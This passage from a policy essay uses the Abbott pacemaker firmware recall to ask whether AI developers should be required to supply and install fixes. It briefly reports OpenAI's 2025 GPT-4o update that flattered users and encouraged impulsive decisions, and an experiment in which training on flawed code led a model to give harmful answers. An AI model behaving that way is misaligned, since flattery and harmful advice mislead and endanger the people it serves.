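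Most doctors had little training for that choice. *Cybersecurity of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Slotwiner, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the subject as a black box to most of them. Yet patients depend on their doctor to weigh a small, hard-to-quantify risk of malfunction or faster battery drain against the risk of an attack. The paper, co-written by Kevin Fu, who had led the Michigan test, points out that an attacker needed significant resources and had to be close to the patient. That would have reassured many doctors who looked into it.

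In a 2019 European survey cited in *Cybersecurity: The need for data and patient safety with cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Das, Siroky and colleagues, 2021), 92 percent of the doctors who responded said that their patients never or rarely raised concerns about the safety of their data during remote monitoring. About 61 percent of the doctors acknowledged cybersecurity issues, but only 38 percent had taken specific steps at their own institution. The survey covered remote monitoring in general, so it is only indirect evidence on the firmware.

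The programmer's design may also have mattered, because declining the update at one visit seems to have made it easier to overlook at the next. Abbott's instructions told doctors who had once declined the update to look for it on a separate patient data screen.

An experiment published in April 2026 offers some evidence on how patients think. In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues asked 2,666 Americans recruited online to imagine that they had a heart block and needed a pacemaker. Participants chose between an internet-connected model, which offered better care, and an unconnected one, which was more secure. The researchers varied who supplied the information (a clinician, the FDA or the manufacturer), the size of the health benefit, and the likelihood and possible effects of a hack. They then asked participants to assume that they had the connected model, told them that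 someone had found a vulnerability in it, and asked whether they would switch off the connection.

Trust in their own doctors and descriptions of an attack as a threat to physical safety were among the strongest predictors of people's initial choices. The source of the information made no detectable difference. People tended to keep their first choice even after hearing about the vulnerability. Longer, more detailed notices raised their confidence in the device's security, particularly notices from a regulator such as the FDA.

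The participants were not choosing whether to have a firmware update, and most had presumably never faced such a decision about an implant. But if real patients behave the same way, a notice from Abbott or the FDA would have persuaded few of them by itself, and a doctor's lukewarm advice would have been decisive. The results also suggest that clinics had little to fear from explaining the flaws in full.

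### A patched transmitter and an old defibrillator

Qian and colleagues describe a patient for whom the missing update mattered even though no one attacked her device. She was 56 and had had an ICD since a cardiac arrest in 2002. Her current device, a Fortify Assura from 2014, was covered by the April 2018 ICD update, not the 2017 pacemaker recall. She used home monitoring and often had the implant checked in person, but no one had installed the new firmware. Qian and colleagues do not say that she or her doctors had refused it.

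The trouble began when her transmitter, running the patched software, connected to her ICD and disconnected several times in a short period. The ICD's old firmware treated this pattern as a possible attack. Its event queue overflowed, and the ICD switched to backup mode, which was meant to protect her.

Backup mode replaced her doctors' settings with standard ones. Her ICD had been set to detect dangerous rhythms from 160 beats a minute, with a separate zone from 214. In backup mode, it had a single zone starting at 146. She also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that can make the whole heart race without being immediately dangerous. A month earlier, one episode had kept her heart above 150 beats a minute for 14 hours. Most likely, another episode raised her heart rate above 146, and the ICD wrongly classified it as a lethal rhythm.

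The patient was sitting on her couch when she received the first shock, and a witness saw her body jolt upwards. Two hours later she received another, felt the implant vibrate and called an ambulance. At the hospital, her pulse, blood tests and examination were normal. Staff restored the implant's settings, prescribed medicine to slow her heart, installed the firmware and sent her home.

The doctors could not prove that the shocks were needless, because an ICD in backup mode does not record the heart's rhythm. An error code showed why the device had reset, but the link to the transmitter patch is less certain, because the doctors blame the patch for the repeated connections without giving the rate of resets before its release. Brewer Matthews, a co-author, worked for Abbott, although the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

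According to Abbott's performance data, which the paper cites, about 250 ICDs had reset in the same way while their patients were on home monitoring. That was 0.30 percent of about 83,000 devices from three families. Measured against worldwide sales, the rate was 0.19 percent. All the resets occurred in ICDs without the new firmware. The new firmware tolerates a different number of connections and responds to a suspected attack by switching off the radio until a clinic reads the device, while keeping the patient's own settings in place.

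For these ICDs, a reset was more than 70 times as common as a replacement caused by the update. Staff can reverse a reset in minutes, and the paper gives no count of how many of the patients were shocked. Even so, leaving the old firmware in place was riskier than updating unless a reset is, on average, less than about a seventieth as bad as an operation to replace the implant. This is a better argument for the ICD update than the security case, because it does not require guessing how likely a hacking attack is. It does not apply to the pacemakers, because the paper gives no comparable figures for them.

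The case also qualifies Saxon's early statement that the transmitter patch had caused no adverse events. Abbott had updated nearly all the active transmitters but only about a quarter of the implants, so most patients probably had a transmitter with new software and an implant with old firmware. A duty on makers to supply patches needs to include testing that combination, since a maker that cannot compel installation knows that many devices will not be updated.

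After treating her, the Inova clinic in Virginia asked all its patients with outdated St. Jude or Abbott implants to come in. Sixty-one came, and none had an adverse reaction. A group that small can rule out only complication rates above about 5 percent, but the effort shows that a clinic can find its unpatched patients and invite them in.

### What other makers did later

Medtronic, a rival maker, had security flaws in how it delivered updates. Its clinic programmers could download software over the internet but did not check for a digital signature proving it was genuine, so an attacker could also have exploited this faster route. Das and colleagues recount that two researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, pointed out the flaws in January 2017 and went public in August 2018. The FDA issued a warning that October, and Medtronic stopped the internet downloads and allowed updates only through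 the programmer's USB port.

Medtronic has since adopted implant updates that install when a clinic reads the device. The patient still has to attend, but staff no longer have to select the update separately. If Abbott's firmware had worked this way, uptake would probably have been much closer to the share of patients who visited a clinic. The drawback is that a pacing-dependent patient could get the update at a routine check, unless staff screen for such patients before they read the device.

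Boston Scientific's corrections of 2025 and 2026 show that the newest software is not always the safest. The company issued an update, SMR5, to deal with a battery problem in its pacemakers, then had to issue another, SMR6, to fix SMR5's unintended effects. The FDA put these corrections in Class I, one class more serious than the St. Jude pacemaker recall. The deaths and injuries reported in connection with the Boston Scientific recall relate to the battery problem and are not evidence that SMR5 harmed anyone. The battery problem was more dangerous than the St. Jude fault, which made the update more urgent, but a rule requiring every clinic to install SMR5 at once would have exposed every eligible patient to its unintended effects before SMR6 was ready.

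## Does the case support requiring updates to AI systems?

The pacemaker case supports requiring AI developers to supply fixes for dangerous flaws and to test them before release. It gives much less support to a general duty to install those fixes. The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, can usually make the change for everyone, but nobody knows where all the copies of an open-weight model are, because anyone can download and run one.

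### The argument from medical recalls

Two research institutes have examined in detail whether the FDA's methods would suit AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with Class III medical devices, which include pacemakers. After interviewing 20 experts, the institute concluded that the models are at least as complex as these devices and potentially as dangerous. It wants the law to require developers to restrict, suspend or retire a model when harmful effects, misuse or security flaws appear, an idea it credits to FDA recalls. It also wants developers to correct reported risks when they can. It leaves open whether an FDA-style recall of a foundation model is feasible, and concedes that many of its interviewees may already have favoured the FDA's approach.

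The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more doubtful and draws mainly on drug regulation. The institute found that the FDA is strongest before a product goes on sale and much weaker afterwards. Many of the experts it brought together concluded that AI did not need an FDA, at least not in the same form.

Both reports argue from FDA regulation in general and don't mention the St. Jude recall, which would have helped their arguments. AI Now points out that a drug is a fixed object, while AI systems keep changing after release. The pacemaker recall changed the product's software and left it in use, rather than removing it as a drug recall does, so it is much closer to what a developer does when it updates a model.

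The FDA also acted early in this case. It confirmed the flaws and pressed for a repair although it knew of no patient harmed by an attack, and it reviewed the firmware before Abbott released it. By contrast, AI Now says American enforcement against AI companies usually starts after journalists, researchers or whistleblowers have exposed harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI regulators to avoid repeating the FDA's own history, in which Congress strengthened the agency only after disasters such as the 1937 sale of a medicine containing a toxic solvent, which killed more than 100 people.

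But the FDA had leverage over Abbott that an AI regulator might lack. AI Now argues that drug companies comply partly because they will need the FDA's approval for their next product. The agency used the same leverage in its 2017 warning letter, when it threatened to hold up Abbott's applications for other devices. American developers of general-purpose models need no such approval, so an AI regulator that could order recalls but not control new releases would have less influence over them than the FDA had over Abbott.

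### What it means to update a model

A developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, which alters its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. It can also add filters that block dangerous requests or answers, or rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It can also withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version.

Retraining is the hardest kind of update to contain. Abbott's engineers could limit the radio commands that a pacemaker would accept without rewriting the code that paces the heart. A model has no such separate parts, because the same parameters contribute to many tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated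 to code. The experiment shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread, though not how often a well-meant fix goes wrong, since the researchers chose bad training data on purpose. Filters and new instructions don't change the parameters, but they can block harmless requests, and determined users can often get around them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the part of the training that had limited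 flattery.

The new version had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. On the night of 27 April it changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

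Each pacemaker needed a clinic visit, so neither a repair nor a bad update could have spread that fast. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. A gradual release limits the damage and can also measure the rate of harm far more precisely than the pacemaker studies did. If a provider gives an update to 1 percent of 500 million users, and none of those 5 million people comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm is probably below 1 in 1.7 million, by the same rule of thumb as for the pacemakers. But this works only if the provider is looking for the right harm. OpenAI's trial showed that people liked the new version, but because people tend to like flattery, that result could not rule out flattery as a harm.

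### Hosted models

A hosted model resembles the Merlin@home transmitter, whose patch was installed automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a provider offering a model through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, keeps a great deal of control and can usually correct risks as they emerge. Requiring the provider to supply a fix is therefore close to requiring it to install one.

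Many providers of hosted AI models let business customers stay on a particular dated version, so that a product they have tested does not change without warning. Those customers do not get a fix made only in a newer version until they switch or the provider retires the old one. They have good reason to be careful about switching. The woman whose defibrillator shocked her had a patched transmitter and an unpatched implant, and a company that built its software around one version of a model could have similar trouble with the next. A rule for hosted models should therefore limit how long a provider may keep offering a version with a known dangerous flaw, and give customers time to test the replacement.

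Users may also object to a change that the provider is technically free to make. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. That replacement was not a safety recall, and a regulator could reasonably override such complaints if the old model were dangerous. But people who had come to depend on GPT-4o lost something when it was removed, whereas the transmitter patch left home monitoring as it was.

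### Open-weight models

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing that invented convincing references. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days, but researchers could still download the model.

Meta would have had a harder job recalling the remaining copies of its open-weight model than Abbott had updating its pacemakers. Abbott could rely on clinics that knew their patients and could call them in, and most of its implants still did not get the new firmware. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it has no clinics to install it and no register of the people who run the old one.

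Many people who run downloaded models have altered them. A company might, for example, train a model further on its own documents. Switching to the developer's new parameters would discard that training, so the company would have to repeat it on the new version and test the result. Some users will also want to keep the flaw, unlike pacemaker patients, who gain nothing from a security hole. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software has a reason to avoid a version that refuses such requests.

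The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes several measures that would help a little. Sites that host models for download would remove those that have shown serious risks, which would slow the spread of new copies but not affect existing ones. Companies would have to disclose which models their products use, including open-source ones. This is the closest measure to a clinic's patient list, because a regulator could use the disclosures to find hospitals and businesses that had not updated. The institute's proposed register of advanced chips, which it compares to the FDA's device identifiers, would be less useful here because it would track the hardware for training and running large models, but not copies of the models.

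A duty to install updates could therefore work for organisations that publicly use an open-weight model, but it would miss private users and criminals. If the danger comes mainly from those groups, the developer needs to find the flaw before release, because a later patch will not reach them.

### Medical devices that contain AI

The analogy is closest for medical devices that use AI, because the FDA already regulates them. The 2022 law that created section 524B also allows the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan," in which a device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. After the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a new use still needs new approval.

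A predetermined change control plan permits updates but does not require them. If a model that reads scans becomes less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner, the plan may allow the maker to retrain it but does not by itself require retraining. Section 524B does not require it either, because that section concerns security flaws, not accuracy. The maker would still have its ordinary duties to investigate and correct faults, so a serious error could lead to a recall.

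*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, a total of 182 times. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. The AI may not have caused every recall, since these devices also contain ordinary software and hardware.

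The early recalls suggest that makers of AI devices should expect to supply fixes soon after launch. They also give reason to be careful with those fixes. The FDA clears most such devices through a route that does not generally require clinical trials, and Lee and her co-authors suspect that this route misses early failures. A maker that tested an update no more thoroughly than the original device could easily miss a failure in the update too.

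### Who must act under existing rules

Laws outside medicine already require fixes, but they place the duty on different people.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Carmakers | Repair safety defects free of charge | In force |
| US rental car rule | Rental companies with more than 35 vehicles | Keep recalled cars off the road until repaired | In force since 2016 |
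| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | Supply free security updates | Main duties from December 2027 |
| US cybersecurity directive 22-01 | Federal civilian agencies | Fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit | Issued November 2021 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, at the Commission's request | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

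Carmakers can now deliver many repairs over the air. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to add safeguards to its Autopilot driver-assistance software, and sent most of them the repair remotely. Four months later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because cars had crashed after receiving it. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and drivers could easily reverse it. Remote delivery solved the problem that had held back the pacemaker firmware, but it did not guarantee that the repair would work or stay in place.

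The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to compulsory installation. Makers must turn on automatic security updates by default where suitable, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Makers have also had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and leaves most purely online services to other laws, so it will have little effect on hosted chatbots.

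Only two of the rules in the table put the duty on an operator. Rental companies must keep unrepaired cars from their customers, and CISA ordered federal agencies to fix listed flaws, normally within two weeks for recent ones. In both cases, an organisation makes the decision and other people bear much of the risk. A pacemaker patient, by contrast, personally faces both the danger of the update and that of an attack. AI Now similarly distinguishes the users of an AI system, such as employers and banks, from the people on whom they use it. A job applicant cannot update the model that rejected her, so the argument for a duty to install is much stronger for an employer's hiring software than for a pacemaker.

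For general-purpose models, the EU has the broadest powers. A provider that ignores a European Commission request to withdraw or recall a model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's AI Act, recalling an AI system can mean returning it to the provider or disabling it, which suits hosted software. The act does not give the developer of an open-weight model any way to disable copies that others have downloaded. The act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, include correcting or recalling a system that breaks the rules. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

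The United States has no comparable federal power over general-purpose models. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, but its law does not let the state order a fix. The best-known federal proposals of 2026, neither of which is law, focus on stopping models rather than repairing them. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026).

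### How fast should a fix come?

Abbott took a year to produce the pacemaker firmware. That would be dangerously slow for many kinds of software in 2026, because AI has made it easier to find and exploit flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026).

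Attackers exploited only about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws. A rule that made everyone fix every flaw at once would require about 70 fixes for every flaw that attackers exploited. Some of the other 69 flaws might have become dangerous later, but each fix also carries its own risk and takes up engineers' time. CISA sets deadlines for fixing flaws that are already under attack, which makes better use of that time but does not protect the first victims.

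The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence that hurried patching causes failures than the headlines suggested. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had failures within a week, but the companies and the government found no sign of a common cause. The director of national intelligence blamed patching only for the NSA's outage, according to the Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. A more persuasive case is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. No law had forced CrowdStrike to hurry, but it sent the update to all its customers at once. With a gradual release, it would have caught the fault after far fewer machines were affected.

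For hosted models, a regulator could require the provider to contain a dangerous flaw within days, by adding a filter, switching off a feature or restoring an earlier version, and allow more time to test a retrained model. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4o, first changing the model's instructions and then restoring the old version. Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version is safer. If the flaw has been there from the start, the provider may have to take the model offline while it prepares a fix, and the regulator will have to consider the effect on the people and businesses that depend on the model.
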